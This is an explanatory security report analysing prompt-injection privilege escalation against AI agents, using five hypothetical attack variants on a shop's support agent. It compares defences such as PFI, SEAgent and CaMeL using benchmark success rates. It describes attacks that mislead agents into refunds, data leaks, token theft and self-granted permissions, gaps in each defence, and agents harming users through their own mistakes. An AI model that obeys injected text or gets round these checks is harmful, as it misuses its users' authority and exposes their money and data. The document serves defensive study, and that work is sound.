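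To include more about the agent, AIVSS combines a CVSS score with a second score based on ten factors that can make a vulnerability worse when an agent is involved. It then adjusts the result with a multiplier for the threat and a factor for existing protections. According to Spektion, the final score is meant to reflect what an agent can do and reach in its particular environment. In EchoLeak, for example, the same email would do far more damage in a company where Copilot can search every document than in one where it can search a single mailbox.

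OWASP cautions that the AIVSS calculation treats ordinal scores, which give only an order, as if they were measurements on an interval scale that can be added together. An agent that scores 1 on a factor is worse than one that scores 0.5, but not necessarily twice as bad. An AIVSS score can help a company decide which agents to repair first, but a small difference between two scores means little.

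## Which defences stop which attacks

If one control stops two attacks for the same reason, the difference between their labels in a security list matters less to a company choosing defences. The five controls compared here act on different things: the model's response to a text, the tools it can request, the path from a text to an action, the credentials, and the settings that the harness reads.

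### Training the model to resist

Developers can fine-tune a model to give instructions in an email or web page less weight than its user's. This depends on learned behaviour and so gives no hard guarantee, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, but the results have improved. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, a single attempt against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes these results for attackers with up to 15 attempts:

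| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |

In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks succeeded, compared with 3.77 per cent of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

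Independent tests give a wider range. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The benchmark *INFUSE* (2026) found an average success rate of 19.6 per cent, but some of the models it tested are old or small, such as GPT-4o mini.

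The attacker in the shop example can easily send a hundred emails, so success over many attempts matters more than success on one. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on another Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 worked 4.7 per cent of the time. At least one of ten attempts worked 33.6 per cent of the time, and at least one of a hundred worked 63 per cent of the time. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance, a hundred attempts would almost always produce a success, so the model apparently resisted the attacks in some test cases however often the attackers tried.

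Some of the lowest attack success rates also depend on software around the model. Anthropic reports that improved safeguards in its browser agent reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0 to 1.4 per cent. VentureBeat reports a rate of about 31 per cent for Opus 4.8 before safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, but a company that runs the same model with its own software around it may get worse results.

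A model that ignores commands injected into emails may still be misled by false data, such as the notice in variant A. In Kim and colleagues' tests, injected commands succeeded against an unprotected agent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, in 12 per cent of tasks, and false data succeeded in 38 per cent. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which could count a data attack as successful as soon as the attacker's data entered a privileged operation.

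Training also has no effect on a token that an attacker has already stolen, as in the later steps of variant C.

### Limiting tools and scopes

A harness can withhold a tool from an agent, and a service can limit the scope of a credential. Google Drive, for example, has one scope for files the user has chosen to share and another for every file. These limits apply no matter what the model reads. If the support agent has no refund tool and no credential for the payment system, an email cannot make it issue a refund itself.

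Scopes do not stop a harmful call that they permit. The support agent needs the permission that variant A exploits, although a per-call check such as ScopeGate can narrow that permission.

Dividing the tools among several agents is not enough either. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do ordinary office, banking and travel tasks while tool results carry injected instructions. They split the tools among two to four specialised agents, with a coordinating agent to delegate the work. Without further protection, attacks succeeded in 36.1 per cent of cases with GPT-4.1, 24.6 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5 per cent with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5 might still fail against attackers who adapt to it.

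### Tracking where data came from

The email in variant A contains a supposed notice from the accounts department, but the harness can record that a stranger sent it. A system that keeps such records can restrict what the stranger's text influences, even if the text misleads the model. Prompt Flow Integrity, SEAgent and CaMeL do this in different ways.

#### Prompt Flow Integrity

Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI), the defence that Kim and colleagues propose, divides an agent in two. A trusted agent has all the user's rights, and an untrusted agent has none by default. Suppose a user asks PFI to find the date and place of a conference and email them to a colleague:

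1. The trusted agent searches the web. PFI stores the page it finds and shows the trusted agent only a label, such as #DATA1.
2. The trusted agent asks an untrusted agent to extract a date and a location from #DATA1.
3. The untrusted agent reads the page. It may follow a command hidden there, but it cannot reach the user's email or files.
4. PFI stores the two answers under new labels and passes these labels to the trusted agent.
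5. The trusted agent requests an email containing the labels. The untrusted agent could not send this email itself, so PFI shows the user the text, its source and its destination, and asks for approval.
6. If the user approves, PFI replaces the labels with the stored text and sends the email.

PFI also asks for approval before the trusted agent follows instructions from an untrusted source, such as an installation guide. Both checks apply the idea of borrowed authority.

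Kim and colleagues tested PFI with four models from 2024. They used AgentDojo, with added attacks based on false data, and 19 file-handling tasks, 14 of which they wrote. With an unprotected agent on GPT-4o, at least one kind of attack succeeded in 81 per cent of AgentDojo tasks. IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that gives each application its own isolated agent, reduced this to 72 per cent, and PFI reduced it to zero. With PFI, the rate was also zero for the other three models and on the file tasks.

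However, Kim and colleagues counted an attack as stopped whenever PFI alerted the user, because the user might then refuse. A hurried user might approve instead. By the same measure, an agent that asked before every tool call also stopped every attack. PFI's advantage over that agent is that it asked 144 times, or about one and a half times per AgentDojo task, instead of 399. They report no false alarms, but they count any alert about untrusted data in a privileged operation as correct, even if the data is harmless.

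With GPT-4o, PFI reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed from 81.4 to 61.9 per cent. Three-quarters of the failures that Kim and colleagues analysed happened because the trusted agent used labels incorrectly or asked the untrusted agent badly formed questions, so newer models might complete more tasks with PFI. PFI also made the AgentDojo tasks 63 per cent slower and 88 per cent more expensive.

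Someone also has to decide which sources PFI should trust. For the tests, Kim and colleagues trusted the user's company addresses, several news sites and all .gov and .edu sites, among others. PFI gives the trusted agent text from these sources without a label or an alert, so an attacker who took over a colleague's mailbox, or could edit a page on a university's site, could still inject a prompt.

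#### SEAgent

SEAgent, the defence by Ji and colleagues, leaves the text visible to the agent and checks the path that leads to each tool call. A developer first gives every tool five labels. The shop's refund tool might get these:

| Label | Possible values | Refund tool |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Local, external, physical | External |
| Action | Read, write, execute | Execute |
| Sensitivity | Low, moderate, high | High |
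| Privacy of the output | General, personal | General |
| Integrity of the output | Trusted, unfiltered | Trusted |

Agents get an integrity label, and databases get labels for integrity and privacy. SEAgent then works as follows:

1. When a user makes a request, SEAgent starts a graph with an arrow from the user to the agent.
2. It adds a node for each tool, database or further agent that becomes involved, and an arrow for each transfer of information.
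3. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the paths in the graph with its policies, starting with the most specific. The first policy that matches determines whether it allows the call, denies it or asks the user.
4. If no policy matches, it allows the call.
5. After each request, it clears the graph and the agent's context. A memory module can restore earlier text that a later request needs, together with the arrows that show where the text came from.

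Ji and colleagues tested four policies. One denies sensitive writes and executions after unfiltered external content. Another stops the agent from sending email after it reads highly sensitive personal data. The other two deny all calls above low sensitivity if an unfiltered database or agent comes earlier in the path.

On InjecAgent, a benchmark of injected instructions in tool results, attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent in 7 to 46 per cent of cases, depending on the type of harm. When the instructions came from a poisoned database, the rate was 50 to 80 per cent. SEAgent reduced the rate to zero in every category. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 39.1 per cent of cases against the unprotected agent, 0.8 per cent against IsolateGPT and none against SEAgent.

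The attack success rate against IsolateGPT on AgentDojo is 0.8 per cent in Ji and colleagues' study but 72 per cent in Kim and colleagues' study. Kim and colleagues included attacks that use false data and counted a task as attacked if any attack on it worked, whereas Ji and colleagues report the success rate of injected instructions. An AgentDojo percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows which attacks were tested and how successes were counted.

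SEAgent's result of zero depends on the tools being honest and correctly labelled. The labels also stay fixed while the agent runs. Ji and colleagues had a language model label InjecAgent's 80 tools and compared its labels with people's. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was 0.95 overall but 0.77 for sensitivity. For example, the model gave low sensitivity to a tool that opens web addresses, while people chose moderate because the tool could lead the user to a phishing site. With the wrong label, SEAgent would not block a call that opened such a site.

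A source can also be labelled as more trustworthy than it is. The shop might label its own customer database as trusted, even though customers type their names and addresses into it. An attacker could open an account and enter his false notice as part of his address.

Ji and colleagues report testing SEAgent only against fixed attacks, not against attackers who adapted to it. They argue that defences based on a model's judgement are vulnerable to adaptive attacks and that fixed policies avoid this weakness. They are right about attacks that change only the wording, because wording cannot change a label or a policy. But an attacker who knew the labels could look for a path that no policy forbids, and SEAgent would allow that path.

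There is even less evidence on confused deputies, only the smart-lock case. Ji and colleagues write that a wildcard in their policies covers indirect paths, but in their pseudocode a pattern matches only paths of its own length. As written, the pseudocode would catch the smart-lock attack, which has one agent in the middle, but miss variant E, in which two agents are between the mail tool and the refund tool.

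How much SEAgent reduces task completion is also uncertain. On a version of API-Bank that puts each task into a single request, SEAgent did slightly better than the unprotected agent on tasks with one tool and worse on tasks with two (71 per cent correct, compared with 79). In the original format, with the memory module on, it averaged 68 per cent, compared with 73. Ji and colleagues do not report how many of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks SEAgent completed under its policies, and they switched the labels and policies off when they tested usefulness with several agents.

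The first policy could block much of the shop's legitimate work. An honest customer's refund follows the same path as variant A, in which the agent reads an email from outside and then makes a highly sensitive call, so the policy would deny both. It would probably deny ordinary replies too, because SEAgent's criteria list sending email as an example of moderate sensitivity. To avoid this, the shop would have to change "deny" to "ask", or add conditions on the arguments, which SEAgent's policy language allows.

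#### CaMeL

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is the closest of the three designs to Hardy's capabilities. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to extend it, describes the basic mechanism:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program that specifies the tool calls. It does this before anyone has opened an untrusted document.
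2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the calls.
3. If the program needs information from untrusted text, it passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return values.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. It could, for example, refuse to email a customer's address to anyone outside the shop.

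CaMeL calls these tags "capabilities", and they restrict what a program may do with a piece of data, whereas Hardy's capability carries the right to use a resource. In both designs, permission depends on the particular item, so a general right to send email is not enough to let a program send a particular address to a particular person.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with two recent models. CaMeL completed 67 per cent of tasks with one model and 71 per cent with the other when its security policies were off, and 37.5 per cent with each when they were on. None of the 588 attack runs that finished with the policies on succeeded, and 5 of 622 succeeded with them off, so most of the protection came from writing the program in advance. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a call that a program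 for the user's task would not normally contain.

Writing the program first does not stop an attacker who only has to change a value the program uses. This is why the front-door attack with a false ID succeeded when Ji and colleagues tried it against CaMeL. A policy could forbid granting access to an ID taken from a message, but then the owner could no longer use a message to identify her daughter.

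Garby and colleagues had the same difficulty with Randori, an agent they built on a formally verified system for tracking data. It completed 75 per cent of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. Across three models, only 2 of 1,296 attacks worked. Both were on a task in which the user asks the agent to make whatever payment a text file specifies, and the attacker has replaced the file's contents. Randori lets its program mark data as trustworthy, and the program had marked this file. Without that option, Randori blocked the attack but could no longer complete legitimate tasks that depend on a file.

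They also found errors in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program sets a variable to "true" and changes it to "false" only if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL does not mark the variable as secret. The variable still reveals that the balance is high, and the program can send it to anyone. Unlike Randori's system, CaMeL has no proof that rules out such leaks.

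An attacker may also influence which part of a correct program runs. If the shop's program issues a refund whenever the email shows that it is approved, the false notice in variant A satisfies the condition. The shop could avoid this by having the program check the accounts department's records. Agents that operate a screen have a similar problem. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a fake cookie banner and altered pixels defeated a version of CaMeL even with additional checks.

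#### Passing text between agents

CaMeL's protection can fail when one protected agent writes to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. They had hidden an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent treated this text as untrusted. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treats such requests as coming from its user. The notification agent's privileged model read the hidden instruction and added the email to its program.

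Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of values. The receiving agent's privileged model sees only the instruction, and the interpreter prevents any tool's output from entering it. On the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, this gave the following average results for five models:

| Protection | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None beyond the model's own resistance | 12.9% |
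| CaMeL on each agent separately | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. The two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost 13.4 points and then a further 0.85. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all these tests without security policies, so the tests measured protection against changes to the agents' programs. An attacker could still succeed by supplying a false account number as a value.

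In variant E, multi-CaMeL would prevent the attacker's email from becoming an instruction to the finance agent. But if the support agent's own program requests a refund and passes the details from the email as values, the finance agent still needs a policy that rejects a stranger's email as proof of approval.

### Short-lived credentials and separate identities

The technician's token in variant C was in a note on a customer's record. If the shop's tokens expired after an hour, the attack would fail even if the agent sent the attacker an old note, because the token in it would no longer work. But an attacker who obtains a fresh token can use a script to exploit it within seconds. A short lifetime then limits how long he has access, provided he cannot renew the token.

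A separate identity for each agent lets the shop revoke one agent's credentials without stopping other programs. It also helps against variant E if the finance agent's harness checks which requests the support agent may make. Neither measure stops variant A or B, where the support agent uses its own valid credentials for calls within its permissions. The benchmarks for PFI, SEAgent and CaMeL do not test attacks that use a stolen token, so they provide no success rates for these measures.

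### Settings the agent cannot write

The Copilot attack depended on the agent being able to edit a settings file. If the operating system denies the agent's account write access to that file, the attack fails no matter what the model has read. The restriction has to apply to shell commands as well as the editing tool, and it has to protect the settings of any other agent on the same machine.

The settings of the other defences also need protection, since an attacker who could edit SEAgent's labels or PFI's list of trusted sources would not need to get past either system. Users can weaken both systems too. SEAgent's "Always allow this pattern" option adds a permanent exception to its policies, and PFI has a similar option for trusting a source. Protecting the settings does not help if a misleading explanation leads the user to choose either option.

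### The five variants against the five controls

Source tracking can stop variants A, B and E because in each one a stranger's text leads to a sensitive action, whether that action is classed as tool misuse, a data leak or identity abuse. Variant C falls under one label, identity abuse, but its two steps need different controls. Source tracking can keep the token out of the email, but once an attacker has the token, only expiry, revocation or a narrow scope limits what he can do with it.

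In the table below, "measured" means that researchers tested the control against attacks of the same general kind, but nobody has tested it on the shop itself. "Reasoned" means that the answer follows from how the control works.

| Variant | Model trained to resist | Limited tools and scopes | Source tracking | Short-lived credentials and separate identities | Settings the agent cannot write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
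| A: refund to the attacker | Less likely to succeed (measured) | No, if the agent needs the refund tool (reasoned) | Yes, if the policy treats the email as untrusted (measured) | No (reasoned) | No (reasoned) |
| B: customer records | Less likely to succeed (measured) | Partly, by limiting which records the agent can read (reasoned) | Yes, if the policy covers outgoing mail (measured) | No (reasoned) | No (reasoned) |
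| C: access token | Less likely to send it; no effect on a stolen token (reasoned) | Limits what the token allows (reasoned) | Can stop the sending; no effect on a stolen token (reasoned) | Limits or prevents its use (reasoned) | No (reasoned) |
| D: wider permissions | Less likely to succeed (reasoned) | Yes, if no tool can change permissions (reasoned) | Yes, if the policy treats the change as sensitive (reasoned) | No, unless the added permission expires (reasoned) | Yes (reasoned) |
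| E: refund by the finance agent | Less likely to succeed (measured) | No, because the finance agent has the tool (measured) | Yes, if the tracking continues from one agent to the next (measured) | Only if the finance agent's harness checks what the support agent may request (reasoned) | No (reasoned) |

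## Is it a separate category?

The shop could use source tracking against variants A, B and E without deciding what to call them. But researchers and vendors disagree about how to classify privilege escalation through misleading instructions. Some consider it a new kind of attack, while others consider it an old one, a combination of known parts, or the general class that includes the other attacks. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also affects what a defender should fix.

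### What would make a category worth having

SQL injection is a good example of a useful security category. In every case, a program builds a database query in a way that lets a user's text become part of the command, so an attacker can type something that changes the query. The main remedy is to send the command and the user's values to the database separately. Two engineers who read the same code will usually agree on whether it has the flaw.

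By that standard, privilege escalation through misleading instructions would deserve its own heading if it had:

1. cases that no existing label covers;
2. a flaw that its cases share and other attacks lack;
3. a remedy that works because it removes that flaw;
4. agreement among the people who apply the label.

A category can be useful without having all four. Phishing, for example, often exploits no software flaw, but companies still train staff to recognise it. A category with none of the four would only add another name to lists that already overlap.

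### Do people agree on the labels?

No known study compares how several people sort the same agent incidents into privilege escalation, tool misuse and identity abuse. Researchers have measured agreement only on related labels.

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, studied GitHub security advisories, which are public notices of flaws in software packages. Two of the researchers independently assigned 100 advisories to categories in the 2025 edition of OWASP's LLM Top 10. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.76. This is a good result, but they could give an advisory several labels, and 37 per cent of the advisories ended up with more than one. They might have agreed less often if they had had to choose a single category for each advisory.

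*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam et al., 2026) collects 253 reports of incidents in which an agent caused harm or helped an attacker. Two language models from different vendors labelled the incidents on six dimensions. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.65 for whether an agent's decision caused the harm to 0.88 for the type of adversary. A third model settled the 134 incidents on which they disagreed. One of the researchers then read 30 incidents and agreed with the final labels for adversary and root cause in all of them.

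The root causes in this study do not include privilege escalation, tool misuse or identity abuse, but two come close. "Untrusted instruction" means that the agent followed text from an untrusted source, and "unchecked authority" means that it took a high-impact step without the confirmation or limit that a human process would require. Variant A has both features. The labelling guide reserves "unchecked authority" for incidents that no other cause fits, so all five variants would probably come under "untrusted instruction". This rule makes it easier to agree on a label, but the label does not show the missing check, which is the part the shop could fix.

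An older test, reported in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), is too small to settle much. Three people tagged five AI security incidents, and their agreement index ranged from 0.65 to 0.78. They disagreed most about how to classify the harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third.

People can also agree on what a label means but disagree about how much the risk matters. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares OWASP's expert ranking of risks with one based on incidents. The weighted kappa was 0.20, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement may be no better than chance. Prompt injection was first in the expert ranking and twelfth in the incident-based one.

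An easy, direct test would be to give a dozen security engineers the logs of the five variants, ask each engineer to pick one entry from OWASP's Agentic Top 10 for each variant, and compare the answers. The volunteers who drafted that list argued over cases very similar to B and E, so the engineers would probably disagree about those two. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes each injection attack on nine dimensions instead of placing it under a single heading.

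### "Every call was permitted"

People who want a separate category argue roughly as follows:

1. The system permits every call that the misled agent makes.
2. The calls lead to a result that the system's owner does not permit.
3. Ordinary privilege escalation exploits a fault in a program, but here no line of code is faulty, so there is nothing to patch.
4. The attack is therefore different in kind and needs its own name.

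#### "Semantic privilege escalation"

Several writers call privilege escalation through misleading instructions "semantic privilege escalation". The earliest dated example found is JumpCloud's *What is Semantic Privilege Escalation?* (2026), an explainer from a company that sells identity management software. JumpCloud updated the page on 27 March 2026, so an earlier version may exist. In April, Chu's *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* defined the term formally without citing a source for it. Adversa AI also uses it. Vendors' pages are evidence that people use the term, but they can't establish that it refers to a distinct kind of attack.

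In JumpCloud's example, an agent reads an employee's department in the company directory and the department's total payroll on a finance dashboard, then calculates the employee's salary. Nobody has misled the agent. The calculation needs more information than JumpCloud describes, because dividing total payroll by headcount gives only the average salary unless the department has one member. Database specialists have long studied this kind of leak as the "inference problem", in which someone combines permitted answers to work out a forbidden one.

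Chu's definition, under which individually authorized calls have a combined effect beyond the intended scope, fits variant B well. Whether it fits variant A depends on what "authorized" means. If it means that the permission table allows the agent to issue refunds, variant A satisfies the definition, even though the refund alone does all the damage. If it means that the shop has approved this particular refund, the refund call is itself unauthorized, and variant A falls outside the definition.

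Other sources make similar claims of novelty. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, by Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, presents "a new attack class" against multi-agent systems. The attack begins with a single, legitimately worded business request. Terra Security's *When AI Becomes* contrasts traditional software, where data is passive, with agents, where "context becomes instruction".

#### Is there really nothing to patch?

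Vendors have patched many such weaknesses, including the one that let Copilot switch off its own approvals. Elad Meged, a founding engineer at the security company Novee, tested coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in configurations that the vendors ship or recommend. He describes the results in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*. In one kind of attack, a bug report contains a few commands that look safe, so the harness approves them and then publishes their output, which contains secrets. Anthropic fixed each weakness that Meged reported. Google's software had failed to enforce a restriction that the operator had set.

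Shifat and colleagues looked for new kinds of weakness in 295 advisories that mention LLM-related components and found none in the code that was specific to LLM systems. Most of the advisories described familiar weaknesses, such as letting outside text run as a command.

This second piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because an advisory normally exists only if someone has found a fault in a published package. No advisory would record a shop's mistake in its own set-up, such as connecting a refund tool to its agent without further checks. Shifat and colleagues themselves conclude that advisories underrepresent the risks that arise through a model. In one of their examples, the advisory correctly reports a code injection flaw but has no field to record that an attacker could reach it through a prompt template.

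A supporter of the separate category could reply that the patches did not end the attacks. According to Meged, each fix moved the boundary of what counted as safe, and he could tell from the change where to look next. In the last round he still recovered secrets through a channel that every earlier fix had left open. This suggests that the fault lay outside the lines Anthropic changed.

But the remedy Meged recommends is also a software change. When a later step uses a result, the harness should check again whether the result is safe in its new context, instead of relying on the earlier approval. So the flaw may be a missing check rather than a faulty line of code. Security specialists already recognise this kind of flaw, and MITRE's list of weaknesses includes missing authorization.

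Another of Chu's findings counts against a separate category. The survey's corpus deals with attacks on tool use in 27 places, and Chu attributes every attack to the harness adding t
 output to the agent's context without marking how far to trust it. If this is right, semantic privilege escalation results from the same flaw as any other indirect injection. However, Chu classified the papers alone, and nobody has checked whether a second person would classify them the same way.

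### An old problem under a new name

Those who consider escalation through misleading instructions a restatement of the confused deputy problem point to the compiler at Tymshare. The operating system permitted every call the compiler made, but the company did not want the result. Like the compiler, a misled agent uses genuine permissions for someone who lacks them, so "every call was permitted" describes both problems.

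The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) applies the term "confused deputy" to agents whose tools let them do far more than produce text. Mellafe Zuvic calls unchecked tool calls the "classic" pattern. Obsidian Security's *AI Agent Privilege Escalation and Over-Permissioned Agents* (2026) describes escalation as "inheritance plus borrowing", where an agent inherits its creator's access and anyone who can prompt the agent borrows it. The company adds that access reviews miss this because they examine who holds permissions, not who can reach the holder. Miller and Shapiro drew the same distinction between permission and authority in 2003.

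This position also comes with a remedy, a check on every call, which Mellafe Zuvic argues works no matter why the model made the request. Suppose an attacker has tampered with a model during training so that a certain phrase makes it change the merchant's payout account. ScopeGate would deny that call for the same reason it would deny one prompted by an email, because the attacker's account is not on the permitted list. This is a good reason not to build a category around misleading text, since it is only one way to confuse the deputy and the remedy does not depend on it.

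Variant B fits this position less well. The compiler caused damage with a single call, while variant B combines several calls that each look harmless. A developer who reads "confused deputy" and adds a check on each call's arguments may still fail to prevent variant B.

Supporters can answer that sending Rosa's address to a stranger is a single call, and that a check could deny it if it had a record of where the address came from, as CaMeL's does. This answer holds only for checks that receive the data's history, and ScopeGate does not receive it.

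The term also no longer applies once the attacker uses the stolen token himself in variant C, or once the agent has its new permission in variant D.

### A route, a flaw and an effect

Another argument against a separate category is that an attack can be divided into a route, a flaw and an effect. The route is injection, the flaw is missing authorization or excessive permission, and the effect is a tool call or a stolen credential. If these three parts describe an attack completely, a further category would add no information.

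Meged's account supports this view. He told Help Net Security that in every case prompt injection was "just the delivery mechanism", and that the vulnerabilities were in how the harness decided what to trust. MITRE likewise calls "prompt injection" an "attack-oriented term", which people may use regardless of which weakness the attack exploits. Kim and colleagues consider the main risk to be a flaw in the agents, which do not follow the principle of least privilege.

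Misleading instructions and privilege escalation can also occur separately. A jailbreak may not give the user any additional access, and the BodySnatcher attack on ServiceNow relied on a forged identity rather than prompt injection.

The five variants divide up as follows:

| Variant | Route | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Email | The harness does not check whether the shop approved the refund | Payment to the attacker |
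| B | Email | The harness does not check whose data is in a reply | Disclosure of customer records |
| C | Email | A token is in text that the agent can read | Stolen credential |
| D | Email | The agent can change its own permissions | New permission |
| E | Email, then a message between agents | The finance agent treats a request as proof of approval | Payment to the attacker |

The route is nearly the same in every row, but the flaws differ and need different fixes. This is evidence that escalation by misleading instructions does not have a single flaw of its own.

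Wang and colleagues developed a way to test which part of an incident caused the harm. They rebuild the incident offline, create a control version that lacks only the suspected cause, and run current models in both. Across 108 replications, five models caused harm in 18 to 33 per cent of runs with the suspected cause and in at most 1 per cent without it.

For an injection, the control version replaces the attacker's text with neutral text of the same length. If the two versions produce different results, the text contributed to the harm, but other changes might also have prevented it. None of the five models caused harm in the replications that Wang and colleagues defended with user confirmation or data-flow tracking. In variant A, the refund would also fail if the email lacked the false notice or if the harness compared the refund with the accounts department's list. The notice and the missing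 check are both causes, but the shop controls only the check.

The claim that nothing is left over needs a qualification. In Meged's example, approving a harmless-looking command was not wrong by itself, and neither was publishing the output of an approved command, but together the two decisions leaked secrets. The account covers this case only if the connection between two steps can count as a flaw. Here, the publishing step relied on an approval that covered only whether the command was safe to run.

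A combination can also deserve a name. "Ransomware" typically refers to an intrusion, the encryption of files and a demand for money, and companies prepare for it as one event. "Escalation by misleading instructions" can still be a useful name even if it covers several problems, but a developer can't tell from the name alone which one to repair.

### A class that contains the others

Ji and colleagues instead treat privilege escalation as the general class. They count any action beyond the minimum the task requires as escalation, and each of their five attack vectors can lead to such an action.

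They write that their definition lets them "subsume and unify" existing attacks that use natural language. They derive the five routes from a formal model of everything an agent receives and sends, so a developer who adds a new source of input can see at once that it is also a new route for attackers. By contrast, OWASP designed its Agentic Top 10 in response to incidents, so it may lack an entry for an attack that nobody has reported yet.

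The disadvantage is that such a broad class barely distinguishes between cases. All five variants belong to it, at least until the attacker uses the token in variant C, yet the shop has to fix them in different places. The definition also depends on a minimal set of actions that nobody can list in advance.

A broad category can still be useful. "Malware" covers viruses, spyware and ransomware, and people find it helpful to have one word for programs they don't want on their computers. A broad category is most useful if its members share a remedy, and SEAgent stopped several kinds of attack with one mechanism.

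However, SEAgent's rules check the path that information took to a risky action and don't use the minimal set needed for the task. SEAgent's success therefore better supports a general class based on influence and information flow than one based on exceeding what the task needs.

### How the positions classify the variants

| Variant | Distinct kind (Chu's definition) | Confused deputy | General class (Ji and colleagues) |
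|---|---|---|---|
| A | Only if "authorized" refers to the permission table | Yes | Yes, through indirect injection |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes, through indirect injection |
| C | The sending of the token, but not its use | The sending of the token, but not its use | The sending of the token, but not its use |
| D | Only if the agent was permitted to change its settings | Yes, until the permissions change | Yes, through indirect injection |
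| E | Only if "authorized" refers to the permission table | Yes, with the finance agent as deputy | Yes, through indirect injection and a message between agents |

None of the five variants needs a new label, because existing lists already have an entry for each, and often more than one. Variant B is the strongest candidate for a special case because the harm depends on a combination of calls, but OWASP includes harmful chains of calls in its definition of tool misuse.

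### Disputes about words and disputes about repairs

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. An article in Lawfare, for example, uses "privilege escalation" for the stage of an attack in which someone gets a model to ignore its safety training, which most security specialists would call jailbreaking. Whether variant A is privilege escalation depends on whether the term requires someone to gain a permission, but the shop has lost 400 euros and needs the same check either way.

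Sources also differ on whether escalation is a form of confused deputy or the reverse, mostly because they define "confused deputy" differently. Ji and colleagues reserve the term for an agent misled by another agent's message, as in variant E. Mellafe Zuvic applies it to any privileged software that carries out a misled model's request, which includes variant A. Confused deputies can be one type of escalation under Ji and colleagues' narrower definition, while most escalations by misleading text involve a confused deputy under Mellafe Zuvic's.

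Other disagreements affect what a defender does. A company that believes there is nothing to patch may rely on training the model and watching for strange behaviour, and never add the missing check. For variant B, the defender has to choose between checking each call separately and tracking data from one call to the next. Here, those who argue for a distinct kind of attack have identified a real weakness in many permission systems, even if it does not require a new category. After variants C and D, stopping the agent is not enough, because the stolen credential or the changed settings remain.

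It also matters whether the category requires an attacker. Of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, 72 caused harm in actual use. Of these, 62 involved no attacker and only two were prompt injections, but 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products were prompt injections. Public reports may exaggerate the difference, because the owner of a deleted database notices at once, while the victim of a successful injection may never find out.

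Their replications support the same conclusion. Agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 26 per cent of runs without an attacker and in none of the runs with an untrusted instruction. The other four models also caused more harm without an attacker, although for DeepSeek-V4-Flash the difference was only one percentage point. A filter for injected instructions has nothing to detect when there is no attacker, but keeping production credentials out of an agent's reach, as Wang and colleagues recommend, limits the damage whether an attacker misled the agent or it made a mistake by itself.
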